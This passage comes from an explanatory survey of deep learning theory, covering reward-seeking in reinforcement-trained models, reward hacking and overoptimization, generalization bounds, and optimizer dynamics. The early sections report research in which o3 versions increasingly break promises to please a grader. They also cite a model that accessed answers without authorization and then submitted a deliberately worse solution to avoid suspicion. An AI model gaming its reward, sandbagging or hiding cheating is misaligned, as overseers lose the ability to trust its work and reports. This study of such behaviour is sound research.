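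| Version of o3 | Broke promise if grader rewards finishing | Broke promise if grader rewards honesty | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Early in training | 40% | 24% | 16 points |
| Late in training | 87% | 9% | 78 points |

In the honesty column, OpenAI's leadership wanted the job done, according to the documents. The late version usually kept its promise and left the job undone, apparently because it believed the grader would reward that. This is close to Turner's own test for a "reward optimizer", which is whether an agent would choose reward without completing the task over completing the task without reward.

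A version from late in training might just be better at absorbing documents. Højmark and colleagues checked this on 14 coding evaluations, using documents about harmless points of style, such as whether to use double quotes. As training went on, the models increasingly followed the grader's preference over those of other authorities. When the documents set two other authorities against each other, the gap stayed flat or changed less. They also tested gpt-oss-120b, an open model from OpenAI, and a version of it that had learned to cheat on tests for reward. The average shift toward the grader's preference was 33 points in the original model and 86 in the version that had learned to cheat.

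The gaps between the rates are more trustworthy than the rates themselves. Both sets of documents made the early version break fewer promises than it had before reading any, probably because all the documents mentioned honesty. The strength of the trend also varied between evaluations. The method can't show whether a model pursues a good grade for its own sake or for some further purpose, such as avoiding modification. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* argues that anyone who finds reward-seeking plausible should take several related motives about as seriously, because they carry different risks.

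The largest doubt is whether the result holds beyond OpenAI's models. *Does RLVR make Olmo a reward seeker?* (vigji, 2026) tried the same method on Olmo 3, an open model whose developers published versions from before and after reinforcement learning, and did not find the effect. Olmo's training may have been too short or too narrow to produce it, or the original result may depend on something peculiar to o3.

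This dispute is one of the clearest in the subject because the two sides made opposite forecasts years before the evidence arrived. The evidence from o3 favors those who expected reward to become a target, but it doesn't confirm their reasoning. The late version of o3 had not tried every action in every state. Its knowledge of graders from pretraining more likely explains the result, as Turner's own mechanism would suggest.

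These experiments do not show a model seizing control of its reward. The o3 models did what they thought the grader would reward, but they did not tamper with the grader. A case from Anthropic's documentation for Claude Mythos, cited by Højmark and colleagues, comes closer. A model gained unauthorized access to the correct answers, then submitted a deliberately worse solution because a perfect score "would look suspicious if anyone checks". The model cheated and concealed it, but did not take permanent control of the scoring. Cohen and colleagues' forecast concerns agents that can outmaneuver people who try to stop them, which these experiments don't test.

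### An equation from evolutionary biology

None of this explains why reward-seeking should grow during training. Soubki, Tan and Cranmer (2026), in *Trait Hitchhiking in LLM Post-Training*, use a formula that George Price derived in 1970 to describe natural selection. Give every possible answer $a$ to a prompt $x$ a score $s$ for some trait, such as 1 if the answer agrees with the user and 0 otherwise. Let $\omega$ be the factor by which one training step changes that answer's probability. Then the average level $T$ of the trait changes by

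$$\Delta T = \text{Cov}(\omega, s)$$

The proof takes one line. The new average is the old average of $\omega s$, and since $\omega$ averages 1, subtracting the old average of $s$ leaves the covariance. (If the score of a given answer can itself change, as it can for something measured inside the network, there is a second term.)

Suppose half of a model's answers agree with the user, and a training step makes those answers 1.2 times as likely and the rest 0.8 times as likely. The covariance is $0.5 \times 1.2 - 0.5 = 0.1$, so agreement rises from 50% to 60%. The rise would be the same even if the reward had nothing to do with agreement, because a trait can become more common by occurring alongside whatever did earn the reward. This is Turner's point about red objects, expressed as an equation.

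Soubki and colleagues tested this on a small language model with half a billion parameters. The model answered multiple-choice arithmetic questions, each with a hint from the user, and earned reward only for correct answers. The share of hints that were right varied from run to run, between 10% and 90%. After 100 updates, models whose hints had been right at least half the time followed almost every wrong hint in a separate test. The sum of the covariances closely matched the measured change.

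It had to match, apart from sampling error, because the equation is true of any change in probabilities. Calculating $\omega$ also requires the probabilities from the updated model, so the formula can account for a training step only after the step has happened. Predicting a step in advance would require working out $\omega$ from the reward, which means knowing how strengthening one answer changes a network's other answers.

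Apollo Research's *Toward a Science of RL Dynamics* (2026) aims to measure which training pressures make a trait more common. Teun van der Weij and colleagues at Apollo, OpenAI, Anthropic and Redwood Research call their framework trait selection decomposition, and they tested it on several reinforcement learning pipelines. The framework predicts that, for the same amount of computing, more varied training favors strategies that work across many environments, such as seeking reward.

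If a model trains on a thousand kinds of task, a trick that helps with one kind is reinforced a thousandth of the time, while guessing what the grader wants could help with all of them. An earlier blog post, *Physics of RL*, turned this into a toy model in which the boundary between learning such tricks and learning to seek reward is nearly a straight line on logarithmic axes. Multiplying the variety of tasks by some fixed factor can then offset each tenfold drop in how often a model thinks about reward at the start. A commenter on the post objected that arithmetic also works across environments and isn't reward-seeking. Variety should therefore favor honest general skills too, and we can't predict from the toy model alone which will prevail.

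The o3 results fit the prediction but don't test it, because they track a single run as the amount of training increased. A proper test would train copies of one model with equal compute, some on a few kinds of task and others on many, then measure how much the grader influences each copy.

### When can nobody exploit a proxy?

A system that pursues its reward would be harmless if the reward captured exactly what its designers wanted. In practice, designers train on a proxy for that true reward. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* (Joar Skalse and colleagues, 2022) examines when a proxy is safe to improve. It calls the proxy and the true reward a hackable pair if some change of policy raises the proxy but lowers the true reward.

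Take a robot that cleans the kitchen with probability $x$ and the bedroom with probability $y$. The true reward is $x + y$, but the proxy is $2x + y$ because someone overrated the kitchen. If the robot can only clean a room always or never, it has four policies:

| Policy | Proxy reward | True reward |
|---|---|---|
| Clean neither | 0 | 0 |
| Bedroom only | 1 | 1 |
| Kitchen only | 2 | 1 |
| Both | 3 | 2 |

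Moving down the table never lowers the true reward, so the proxy is unhackable. It becomes hackable if the robot can act at random. Cleaning the kitchen half the time scores 1 on the proxy and 0.5 on the true reward, while cleaning the bedroom 80% of the time scores 0.8 on both. Switching from the bedroom policy to the kitchen policy therefore raises the proxy reward but lowers the true reward.

Skalse and colleagues proved that two rewards are normally hackable, meaning that some change of policy raises one and lowers the other. If the available policies include every small random variation around some policy, the only exceptions are when both rewards rank all the policies identically or one of them gives every policy the same score. This is because expected reward is a weighted sum of how often the agent takes each action in each state. Outside those two exceptions, some small change in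 these frequencies raises one sum and lowers the other.

Language models sample their words at random, so the theorem roughly fits them, although a network may not be able to make every small variation separately. The theorem implies that almost any imperfect reward can be exploited. It does not predict whether training will find a way to exploit it, or how much true reward will be lost.

### Rising and falling reward

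In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization* (2022), Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton measured the loss in true reward from optimizing against a proxy. Reward models are networks that learn to score answers from people's comparisons. Collecting human judgments throughout the experiment would have cost too much, so Gao and colleagues used a reward model with 6 billion parameters as the true reward. They had it label about 100,000 comparisons and trained smaller proxy models on those labels. They then optimized a language model against each proxy and tracked the true score.

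One way to optimize is best-of-$n$, which means generating $n$ answers and keeping the one with the highest proxy score. To measure how far this moves from the original model, they used the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, the average logarithm of how many times likelier the new procedure makes the answers it gives. For best-of-$n$, it can be calculated without running anything. Rank all possible answers from worst to best by a number $u$ between 0 and 1, so that the original model's answers are spread evenly. The best of $n$ has density $nu^{n-1}$, and therefore

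$$\text{KL} = \int_0^1 n u^{n-1} \log\!\left(n u^{n-1}\right) du = \log n - \frac{n-1}{n}$$

For $n = 16$ this is $2.77 - 0.94 = 1.84$ nats, the unit for natural logarithms. The formula assumes that no two answers tie, and Ahmad Beirami and colleagues showed in 2024 that it is in general an upper limit. For example, a model that gives the best answer half the time can move at most $\log 2$, or 0.69 nats, however large $n$ is.

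With $d = \sqrt{\text{KL}}$, the true reward followed these curves:

$$R_{\text{best-of-}n}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta d) \qquad R_{\text{RL}}(d) = d(\alpha - \beta \log d)$$

The constants $\alpha$ and $\beta$ are different for the two methods and come from fitting the data. Setting $\alpha = 1$ and $\beta = 0.25$ for illustration, best-of-$n$ goes like this:

| $n$ | KL (nats) | $d$ | True reward |
|---|---|---|---|
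| 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 1.35 | 0.90 |
| 147 | 4.00 | 2.00 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 5.91 | 2.43 | 0.95 |
| 60,000 | 10.00 | 3.16 | 0.66 |

The proxy score keeps rising all the way down the table. Past 147 answers, the extra selection mostly finds answers that the proxy overrates.

Gao and colleagues chose the best-of-$n$ formula from runs with $n$ up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results of runs with $n$ up to 60,000, although nobody had derived these curves from a theory of networks. Larger proxies lost less true reward, and the constants changed smoothly with proxy size. The formula for reinforcement learning is less convincing because its slope is infinite at $d = 0$, so it can't be right near the start of training. Reinforcement learning also needed a much larger KL than best-of-$n$ for the same gain, so KL values aren't comparable between the two methods.

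Later studies have found the same general pattern. In 2024 Rafael Rafailov and colleagues found the same rise and fall in methods that train directly on people's comparisons, without a separate reward model. The formula for reinforcement learning also fitted their results, on models of up to about 7 billion parameters. In 2025 Hadi Khalaf and colleagues showed that a broad class of selection methods, including best-of-$n$, inherently produces this pattern when the proxy is flawed.

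In 2024, Thomas Kwa and colleagues proved that the pattern could break down if a proxy's errors are heavy-tailed, meaning that enormous overestimates are rare but more likely than an exponential distribution would allow. A model could then earn an arbitrarily high proxy score while staying close to the original model and gaining no true reward. They also measured the errors of real reward models and found them consistent with light tails. This is one of the few cases in which the people who proved a theorem about AI tested the assumption connecting it to real systems.

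All of these experiments concern proxies based on human or simulated preferences. Training for reasoning models relies heavily on automatic checks, such as whether a program passes its tests, and a developer can learn nothing about those checks from $\alpha$ and $\beta$ measured on a reward model. To measure the two values for the checks, the developer would need a trustworthy score for whether the program does what the user wanted. Gao and colleagues could consult a 6-billion-parameter model that stood in for human judgment, but a developer who had such a score would use it for training.

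## Why did theories of generalization not foresee deep learning?

Nearly every neural network is useful only if it generalizes, meaning that it works on data it wasn't trained on. A reward model, for example, learns from a limited number of comparisons and then has to score answers that nobody has compared. Researchers use statistical learning theory, which Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis founded in Moscow around 1970, to try to prove that a learner will generalize before anyone tests it on new data. It was the leading mathematical theory of machine learning when deep networks became widely successful in the early 2010s, but its standard results gave no reason to expect that success.

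### Counting what a model can fit

A classifier's true error rate is the rate it would have on unlimited data from a given source. If we choose one classifier before looking at any data, then test it on $n$ examples drawn independently from that source, its error rate on them will probably be close to its true error rate. The chance that the two differ by more than $\varepsilon$ is at most $2e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$.

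Training breaks this argument because it picks a classifier after seeing the examples. Out of many candidates, one may fit them by luck. The simplest repair is to add up the chances of failure for all $N$ candidates. With probability at least $1-\delta$, every candidate then satisfies

$$|\text{true error} - \text{training error}| \leq \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2N/\delta)}{2n}}$$

This is a generalization bound. For 1,000 candidates, 50,000 examples and $\delta = 0.05$, the right-hand side is about 0.01, so a classifier with a training error of 3% has a true error of at most about 4%. The bound holds for all the candidates at once, which mathematicians call uniform convergence.

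A network's parameters can take infinitely many values, so $N$ is no use. Vapnik and Chervonenkis replaced it with what is now called the VC dimension, the largest number of points that a class of models can label in every possible way. Straight lines in a plane can label the corners of a triangle in all eight ways, but they cannot do the same for any four points. If the four points form a quadrilateral, no line can separate one pair of opposite corners from the other, which is the exclusive-or problem again. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line can separate it from all three. The VC dimension of lines is therefore 3.

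For a model with VC dimension $d$ trained on $n$ examples, the bound is of order $\sqrt{d/n}$, leaving out constants and logarithms. With $d = 1{,}000{,}000$ and $n = 50{,}000$, that is about 4.5, which is vacuous because an error rate can't exceed 1. Lowering the bound to 0.1 would take 100 million examples.

A vacuous bound is still true. *Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) explains that the theory proves a class of models needs a finite VC dimension to have a guarantee covering every possible source of data. A class without a useful guarantee may still do well on the sources we care about. But many people took the theory as a forecast. A standard textbook, quoted in *Reconciling modern machine learning practice and the bias-variance trade-off* (Belkin, Hsu and colleagues, 2018), warned that a model that makes no mistakes in training has overfitted,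 meaning it has learned the quirks of its examples, and "will typically generalize poorly". Minsky and Papert had made much the same mistake when they treated a missing theorem as evidence of failure.

In 1998 Peter Bartlett proved a bound on generalization error, for one kind of network, that depended on the size of the weights rather than their number. This was an early sign that big networks could generalize, but the bound didn't apply to the networks that later succeeded.

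### Learning random labels

One way to save the theory was to suppose that training reaches only a small, simple subset of the functions a network can represent. The blog post *The paper that killed deep learning theory* recalls "cautious optimism" in early 2016 that someone would find the right measure of this simplicity.

Later that year Zhang, Bengio and colleagues (2016), in *Understanding deep learning requires rethinking generalization*, ended most of that optimism. They trained standard networks on CIFAR-10, a collection of small pictures in ten classes with 50,000 training images. They then trained the same networks, with the same settings, on five kinds of corrupted data:

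- some labels replaced with random ones
- all labels replaced with random ones
- pixels shuffled in the same way in every image
- pixels shuffled differently in each image
- random noise in place of the images

The networks fitted the training data perfectly or almost perfectly in every case. These are the results for true and fully random labels, without any of the usual techniques against overfitting:

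| Network | Parameters | Training accuracy, true labels | Test accuracy, true labels | Training accuracy, random labels | Test accuracy, random labels |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Inception | 1,649,402 | 100% | 85.75% | 100% | 9.78% |
| AlexNet | 1,387,786 | 100% | 76.07% | 99.82% | 9.86% |
| Three plain layers | 1,735,178 | 100% | 52.39% | 100% | 10.48% |
| One plain layer | 1,209,866 | 100% | 50.51% | 99.34% | 10.61% |

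Random labels have no relation to the images, so test accuracy fell to 10%, the same as guessing. According to the blog post, memorizing the random labels took only 1.5 to 3.5 times as long as learning the true ones. On ImageNet, which has about 1.3 million training images in 1,000 classes, a larger Inception network reached 95.2% training accuracy on random labels, even though Zhang and colleagues had not adjusted the settings for the new task.

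No measure of complexity that ignores the labels can explain these results. Such a measure depends only on the network and the training method, which were the same for the true and random labels, so it gives the same bound on the gap between training and test error for both. With random labels, Inception's training error was zero and its test error was about 90%, so a valid bound must be at least about 90 percentage points. The same bound applies to the true labels, where the gap was only 14 points.

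VC dimension, Rademacher complexity and uniform stability all ignore the true labels, so none of them could explain why deep networks generalize. Rademacher complexity measures how well a class of models can fit random labels, and it is close to its maximum for these networks. Uniform stability limits how much one training example can affect the result, whatever the labels are.

Another possible explanation was regularization, meaning techniques that discourage complicated solutions, such as penalizing large weights. When Zhang and colleagues switched off all of these techniques on ImageNet, test accuracy dropped from 77.8% to 59.8%, still far above the 0.1% expected from guessing. With two of the techniques back on, the network still fitted 91% of random labels. Regularization therefore helped the network generalize but wasn't necessary for it, and it wasn't enough to prevent memorizing.

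### More data, worse bounds

Theorists responded with bounds that do depend on the data, for example through how far training moves the weights. Nagarajan and Kolter (2019), in *Uniform convergence may be unable to explain generalization in deep learning*, tested several on a five-layer network that recognizes the handwritten digits of the MNIST dataset. Test error fell with the number of training examples $m$ roughly as $m^{-0.43}$, while the bounds grew at least as fast as $m^{0.68}$. Ten times as much data therefore cut the error by a factor of about 2.7 and raised the bounds by a factor of at least 4.8. These results are for training on one example at a time, and the bounds behaved better with larger batches.

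They also proved that in some cases no bound based on uniform convergence can work. Their simplest case is a linear classifier whose inputs have a short part that reveals the class and a very long part that is pure noise. Training lines up some of the weights with the signal and fills the rest with the noise from the training examples. A positive score means a correct answer:

- On a new example, the signal adds 4 to the score. The new noise has almost nothing in common with the old, so it adds or subtracts only about 1 if there are 1,000 noise dimensions per training example. The answer is nearly always right.
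- On a training example, the classifier also recognizes that example's own noise, which adds 32. The score is about 36.
- Now reverse the sign of the noise in every training example. The score becomes $4 - 32 = -28$, and the classifier gets every one of them wrong.

The reversed dataset is exactly as likely as the original, because noise is as likely to be positive as negative. A uniform convergence bound has to cover nearly all likely datasets and every classifier that training produces from them. That includes a classifier that gets every example in one dataset wrong but is almost never wrong on new data, so the bound is close to 1. Restricting the class to classifiers that generalize well doesn't help, because this classifier would still be included.

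Nagarajan and Kolter did the same with a real two-layer network. The two classes were points on two spheres, one slightly larger than the other. Moving each training point onto the other sphere and changing its label produced a typical dataset in which the network misclassified every point. The claim that large networks trained on natural data behave this way is a conjecture, and the proof doesn't cover training with explicit regularization.

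### A second descent

Textbooks taught that test error follows a U-shaped curve as a model grows. It first falls because the model captures more of the pattern, then rises because the model starts fitting noise. Belkin and colleagues tested models beyond that range. On 10,000 MNIST digits, a model with random features followed the U until it had 10,000 features, just enough to fit the training data exactly, at which point it was useless. With more features, its error fell again and ended up below the lowest point of the U. They named this shape double descent and also found it in two-layer networks and in random forests, which average many decision trees.

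A toy case shows why the error can fall again. Suppose there is one training example with a target of 1, and every feature has the value 0.1. A model with one feature needs a weight of 10, so a small change in that feature changes the output a lot. A model with 100 features can give each one a weight of 0.1, which makes the length of the weight vector 1. Training that starts from zero finds this solution, the shortest vector that fits the example. Adding features therefore allows a fit that is less sensitive to small changes, even though the model is more complex by parameter count.

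In 2019 Preetum Nakkiran and colleagues found double descent in modern deep networks, both as the networks grew and as training went on. As a consequence, adding data can increase the error, because a model that easily fits a smaller dataset may barely fit a larger one. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) works this out for a simpler model.

*Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different* (Wilson, 2025) traces the double descent peak to work by Manfred Opper and colleagues in 1989, before the peak had that name. Opper is a statistical physicist, and his field calculates how a typical learner behaves instead of bounding the worst case. The best claim to predicting double descent in advance therefore belongs to statistical physics rather than to the tradition that produced the VC dimension. Statistical physics now has exact formulas for the curve in linear models, but a complete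 theory for deep networks "remains elusive", according to *Deep Learning Theory through the Lens of Statistical Physics* (2026).

The practical importance of double descent is easy to overstate. Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, note that it fades with suitable regularization and generally doesn't show up when researchers measure how language models improve with size. The weaker lesson that a model can fit its training data exactly and still generalize remains true.

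### Bounds that beat guessing

Wilson thinks nobody needed to rethink generalization. His example is a polynomial with powers of $x$ up to 150 and a penalty that grows with the power:

$$\text{loss} = \text{misfit} + \sum_j \gamma^j w_j^2$$

With $\gamma = 2$, the penalty on a coefficient of $x^{10}$ is 512 times the penalty on the same coefficient of $x$. The fitted polynomial is a simple curve when the data are simple, but when the data are pure noise, the fit uses the high powers and matches the noise perfectly. A well-understood model can therefore show the same behavior that Zhang and colleagues saw in neural networks.

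The matching theory is a small change to the first bound in this section. Instead of sharing the permitted failure probability $\delta$ equally among the candidates, give each candidate $h$ a share $P(h)$, fixed before seeing the data. Then with probability at least $1-\delta$,

$$\text{true error} \leq \text{training error} + \sqrt{\frac{\ln\frac{1}{P(h)} + \ln\frac{1}{\delta}}{2n}}$$

A network that compresses to $b$ bits can have a share of about $2^{-b}$, as in Solomonoff's prior. With 50,000 examples, the second term is 0.19 for a network of 5,000 bits. Storing Inception's parameters uncompressed, at 32 bits each, would make it 19. A large network can therefore have a useful bound only if it compresses enormously. PAC-Bayes bounds, which David McAllester introduced in the late 1990s, need fewer bits because they describe a range of good networks instead of a single one.

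In 2017 Gintare Karolina Dziugaite and Daniel Roy used PAC-Bayes to get a bound below 100% on the error rate of a network that sorted MNIST digits into two groups and had far more parameters than training examples. In 2024 Sanae Lotfi and colleagues got a similar result for a language model the size of the smallest GPT-2.

| Case | Bound | Measured | Guessing |
|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, true labels | 16.1% error | 3.4% error | 50% error |
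| MNIST, random labels | 135% error | 50.3% error | 50% error |
| Language model | about 12 bits per token | 4 to 5 bits, for an ordinary model of this size | 15.6 bits |

The bound for random labels is vacuous, as it should be, so this kind of bound passes the test that the VC dimension failed. The language-model bound is better than guessing but far from the true value, and it covers a compressed model that predicts worse than an ordinary one. Wilson also cites a 2022 bound of 16.6% on CIFAR-10, which would be a respectable error rate. Lotfi and colleagues got that figure by using part of the training data to choose $P$. When they chose $P$ without any of the data, their bound was 58.2%.

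Sterkenburg and colleagues object that compression bounds don't answer the main question. The bounds are tight only if the networks that fit the data are also compressible, which depends on the data and doesn't follow from the theorem. What counts as simple also depends on the choice of coding language, the same freedom that undermined the Legg-Hutter measure. Wilson can reply that a bound is valid for any $P$ fixed in advance, so a small bound is a real guarantee.

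A compression bound can guarantee how well a network generalizes only after someone has trained the network and found that it compresses. The mathematics was available in the 1990s, but nobody used it to predict that networks with millions of parameters would compress well enough. Researchers still disagree about why they do. Many credit gradient descent with steering toward simple solutions, but Wilson cites experiments in which randomly guessing parameters until a set fitted the data produced networks that generalized about as well as those trained by gradient descent.

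### Forty ways to rank a network

A bound can be true and still be a bad predictor. Suppose network A has a true error of 5% and a bound of 40%, while network B has a true error of 10% and a bound of 30%. Both bounds hold, but anyone who chose the network with the lower bound would pick the worse one.

In 2019 Yiding Jiang and colleagues tested how well such measures predict generalization. They trained more than 10,000 image networks with different widths, depths, learning rates and other settings, and computed over 40 complexity measures for each. They checked whether networks with higher complexity had larger gaps between training and test performance. Measures based on counting parameters tended to rank the networks backwards, and so did several based on the size of the weights. Measures of sharpness, which is how steeply the loss curves upward around the trained parameters, did best.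 Some of these came from PAC-Bayes bounds, so theorists had at least identified a useful quantity.

That success did not hold up well in later studies. In 2020 Dziugaite and colleagues looked at the same kind of data one setting at a time and found that every measure failed badly in at least one setting, which the averages had hidden. In 2023 Maksym Andriushchenko and colleagues tested sharpness on more modern networks, including transformers. Sharpness often tracked the learning rate better than generalization, and in some cases sharper networks did better on unfamiliar data.

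Engineers can estimate a network's error without any theory of networks by testing the finished network on examples kept out of training. If they keep back 10,000 examples, the formula for a single classifier guarantees, with 95% confidence, that the measured error is within 1.4 percentage points of the true error. To be useful, a theory would need to predict the error before training, which calculations for infinitely wide networks can do in some cases, or explain why the error is low.

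### The compression phase

The information bottleneck theory tried to explain it, and made a prediction that others could check. Naftali Tishby, a physicist and computer scientist in Jerusalem, had proposed with colleagues in 1999 that a good internal representation $T$ of an input $X$ should keep only what is relevant to the answer $Y$. It should minimize

$$I(X;T) - \beta\, I(T;Y)$$

where $I$ is mutual information, the number of bits that knowing one quantity reveals about another, and $\beta$ sets how much the answer matters.

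In 2017 Ravid Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby reported that networks do this in two phases. In a short first phase, the layers gain information about the answer, and in a much longer second phase, they lose information about the input. They attributed this compression to the randomness of training on small batches and argued that it explains why deep networks generalize. Their evidence came from small networks with 12 binary inputs. Each unit applied the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 to 1. To calculate $I$, Shwartz-Ziv and Tishby sorted these outputs into 30 equal bins.

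Andrew Saxe and colleagues showed in 2018 that the bins and the tanh function could produce the compression by themselves. Take a unit that computes $\tanh(wx)$ for inputs of 1, 2 and 3. When $w = 0.3$, the outputs are 0.29, 0.54 and 0.72, which fall into three different bins, so each bin corresponds to one input. When $w = 3$, all three outputs are above 0.99 and fall into the same bin, so the inputs can't be told apart by bin. Weights usually grow during training, so the measured information falls even though the exact outputs still differ.

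Saxe and colleagues then replaced tanh with the function that most modern networks use, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones alone, and the compression phase mostly disappeared. They found that networks could show either compression or generalization without the other. Compression also occurred when they trained on all the data at once, without the randomness that was supposed to cause it.

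Tishby and Shwartz-Ziv replied that Saxe's group had estimated the information badly, and that better estimates would show compression in these networks too. They were partly right. In 2019 Ivan Chelombiev and colleagues used bins that adapt to the range of each network's outputs, and found that compression can happen without a squeezing function like tanh. But the amount of compression varied greatly between networks that differed only in their random starting parameters, and only compression in the last layer correlated with better generalization.

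The original claim, that compression is a general phase of training and the reason deep networks generalize, has been refuted. It was still better science than most of the bounds, because it predicted a curve that other researchers could check for, and within a year another group failed to find it.

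## Do optimization theorems describe how networks train?

Optimization theory studies when algorithms such as gradient descent reduce a loss, and how fast. Most of its theorems assume a far better-behaved loss than a network's, but some still predict real training well. The most popular training method for language models became standard even though its original convergence proof was wrong.

### How large a step is too large?

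Take a loss with one parameter $x$, a minimum at $x^*$ and constant curvature $h$, so that $L = \tfrac{1}{2}h(x-x^*)^2$. The gradient is $h(x-x^*)$, and one step of gradient descent with learning rate $\eta$ gives

$$x_{t+1} - x^* = (1-\eta h)(x_t - x^*)$$

With $\eta = 0.1$ and $h = 19$, every step multiplies the error by −0.9. The parameter jumps across the minimum but lands a little closer each time, and after 50 steps the error is about 0.5% of its original size. With $h = 21$, every step multiplies the error by −1.1, and after 50 steps it is 117 times as large. The boundary is at $h = 20$, or $2/\eta$ in general.

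With many parameters, the curvature of the loss depends on the direction. If the curvature in each direction is the same everywhere, the largest curvature determines whether training diverges. The largest curvature at the network's current parameters is called the sharpness.

The standard convergence theorem for gradient descent assumes that the sharpness never exceeds some number $\ell$ below $2/\eta$. Each step then lowers the loss by at least $\tfrac{1}{2}\eta(2-\eta\ell)|\nabla L|^2$. The loss can't fall below its minimum, so these decreases add up to at most $L_0 - L_{\min}$, where $L_0$ is the starting loss. After $T$ steps, the smallest gradient so far must satisfy

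$$|\nabla L|^2 \leq \frac{2(L_0 - L_{\min})}{\eta(2-\eta\ell)\,T}$$

Gradient descent therefore gets arbitrarily close to a flat point, though not necessarily one with low loss. To apply the theorem to a network, we must assume that its sharpness stays below $2/\eta$.

### Sharpness rises to the limit

In *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability*, Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) measured sharpness while training many kinds of network, using the full dataset at every step. Sharpness usually rose until it reached $2/\eta$, then stayed at or just above that value. The loss went up and down from step to step but fell over the long run.

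In one run, $\eta$ was 0.01, so the limit was 200. When the sharpness crossed 200, the parameters began to swing back and forth along the sharpest direction, a little further each time, as the formula predicts. After about 215 steps the loss spiked, then started falling again. In another run, Cohen and colleagues cut the learning rate to 2/300 after the sharpness had settled at 200, and the sharpness immediately started rising again.

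Staying below the limit would have made training much slower. For VGG, a standard image network, the sharpness would rise from 6.3 to 2,227.6 if the steps were infinitely small, so training at a learning rate low enough to remain stable throughout would take at least 16,622 steps. With $\eta = 0.16$, training took 329 steps.

The classical theory predicted the threshold correctly because the threshold depends only on the curvature at the network's current weights. The same calculation for gradient descent with momentum, which repeats a fraction $\mu$ of the previous step, gives a limit of $(2+2\mu)/\eta$, and the sharpness settled there too. The prediction of divergence failed because it assumes that the curvature stays the same as the swings get larger, and in a network the curvature changes.

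The stability threshold for quadratic losses has been known for decades, but it gave no reason to expect that networks would settle at it. In 2020, Stanisław Jastrzębski and colleagues came close to predicting that they do. Based on experiments with small batches of data, they conjectured that sharpness grows until training is about to become unstable. Simon and colleagues now list the edge of stability among deep learning's simple empirical laws, which they compare to Hooke's and Kepler's laws.

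### What stops the divergence

*Self-Stabilization* (Damian, Nichani and Lee, 2022) supplies the missing explanation by expanding the loss to one order higher than usual. When the parameters swing a distance $x$ along the sharpest direction, the gradient gains an extra term, $\tfrac{1}{2}x^2\nabla S$, where $\nabla S$ points in the direction in which the sharpness $S$ rises fastest. Gradient descent moves against the gradient, so the swing causes it to reduce the sharpness.

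Let $y$ be the amount by which the sharpness exceeds $2/\eta$. In simplified form,

$$x_{t+1} = -(1+\eta y_t)\,x_t \qquad y_{t+1} = y_t + \eta\left(a - \tfrac{1}{2}b\,x_t^2\right)$$

where $a$ measures how strongly training pushes the sharpness up and $b$ is the squared length of $\nabla S$. If $a = 50$ and $b = 1{,}000{,}000$, the two forces balance at $x = \sqrt{2a/b} = 0.01$. While $y$ is positive, the swings grow. Once they pass 0.01, the sharpness falls, and when it drops below the limit the swings shrink and the sharpness can rise again. Biologists use equations of the same form for foxes and rabbits.

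A fuller version of these equations closely tracked the loss and sharpness of three small networks, including a two-layer transformer. But it needs values such as $a$ and $b$, which Damian and colleagues calculated along an idealized training path for the same network, so forecasting a run this way would take about as much work as the run itself. It also covers only one unstable direction, while real networks usually develop several, and the oscillations along them interact chaotically.

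Cohen, Damian and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Optimization in Deep Learning with Central Flows*, gave up on following each swing and calculated the average path instead. Swings in opposite directions cancel, but their squares don't, so with one unstable direction the averaged parameters $w$ follow

$$\frac{dw}{dt} = -\eta\left[\nabla L(w) + \tfrac{1}{2}\sigma^2\,\nabla S(w)\right]$$

where $\sigma^2$ is the average of $x^2$. They chose the only value of $\sigma^2$ that holds the sharpness at $2/\eta$, which is the same $2a/b$ as before. The swings also raise the average loss by $\sigma^2/\eta$, or 0.01 in the example if $\eta = 0.01$. A more general equation handles any number of unstable directions.

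They ran this averaged equation and real training from the same starting parameters on six architectures, including a convolutional network and a transformer. The two paths generally stayed close, while the usual equation, which lacks the sharpness term, drifted away once training reached the edge of stability. The averaged equation also predicted the smoothed loss curve and the typical size of the swings, even when individual swings looked erratic, a more detailed test than most theories of deep learning have passed.

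The derivation is not rigorous, however, and the fit gets worse at high learning rates, after very large spikes, and in networks that use functions with sharp corners, such as ReLU, which replaces negative sums with zero. The fit is also worse for cross-entropy, the loss used for language models, than for squared error. Solving the equation takes so much computation that Cohen and colleagues could do it only for small networks.

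Sharpness doesn't always rise during training, and nobody yet has a general explanation of why it does. Lee and Lee (2026), in *A Journey to the Edge of Stability*, trained small image networks with ten optimizers and learning rates from 0.0000001 to 1. At high rates, sharpness was inversely proportional to the learning rate, with a constant that depended on the optimizer's formula. At low rates, the networks finished less sharp than they started.

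Lee and Lee used large batches of 4,096 images. Cohen and colleagues had noted in 2021 that with small batches, the sharpness doesn't always settle at a fixed value. Arseniy Andreyev and Pierfrancesco Beneventano reported in 2024 that the average curvature of each batch's loss along that batch's gradient does settle near $2/\eta$. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) extends the self-stabilization account to small batches.

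### Adam's faulty proof

Language-model developers have mostly used Adam, which Diederik Kingma and Jimmy Ba introduced in 2014, or a close variant. Adam gives every parameter its own step size. It keeps running averages of the parameter's gradient $g$ and of $g^2$ and, leaving out two small corrections, updates the parameter by

$$m \leftarrow \beta_1 m + (1-\beta_1)g \qquad v \leftarrow \beta_2 v + (1-\beta_2)g^2 \qquad \theta \leftarrow \theta - \eta\,\frac{m}{\sqrt{v}}$$

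Kingma and Ba included a convergence theorem for convex losses in their paper introducing the Adam optimizer. A loss is convex if a straight line between any two points on its graph never passes below the graph, as with a bowl. According to the theorem, Adam's average regret goes to zero, where regret is the extra loss Adam incurs compared with the best fixed choice of parameters.

Adam's convergence proof was wrong. *On the Convergence of Adam and Beyond* (2019), which Sashank Reddi and colleagues first presented in 2018, traced the mistake to an assumption that the effective step size $\eta/\sqrt{v}$ never grows. Here $v$ is a running average of squared gradients that gives older gradients less and less weight, so it can fall, which makes the effective step size grow.

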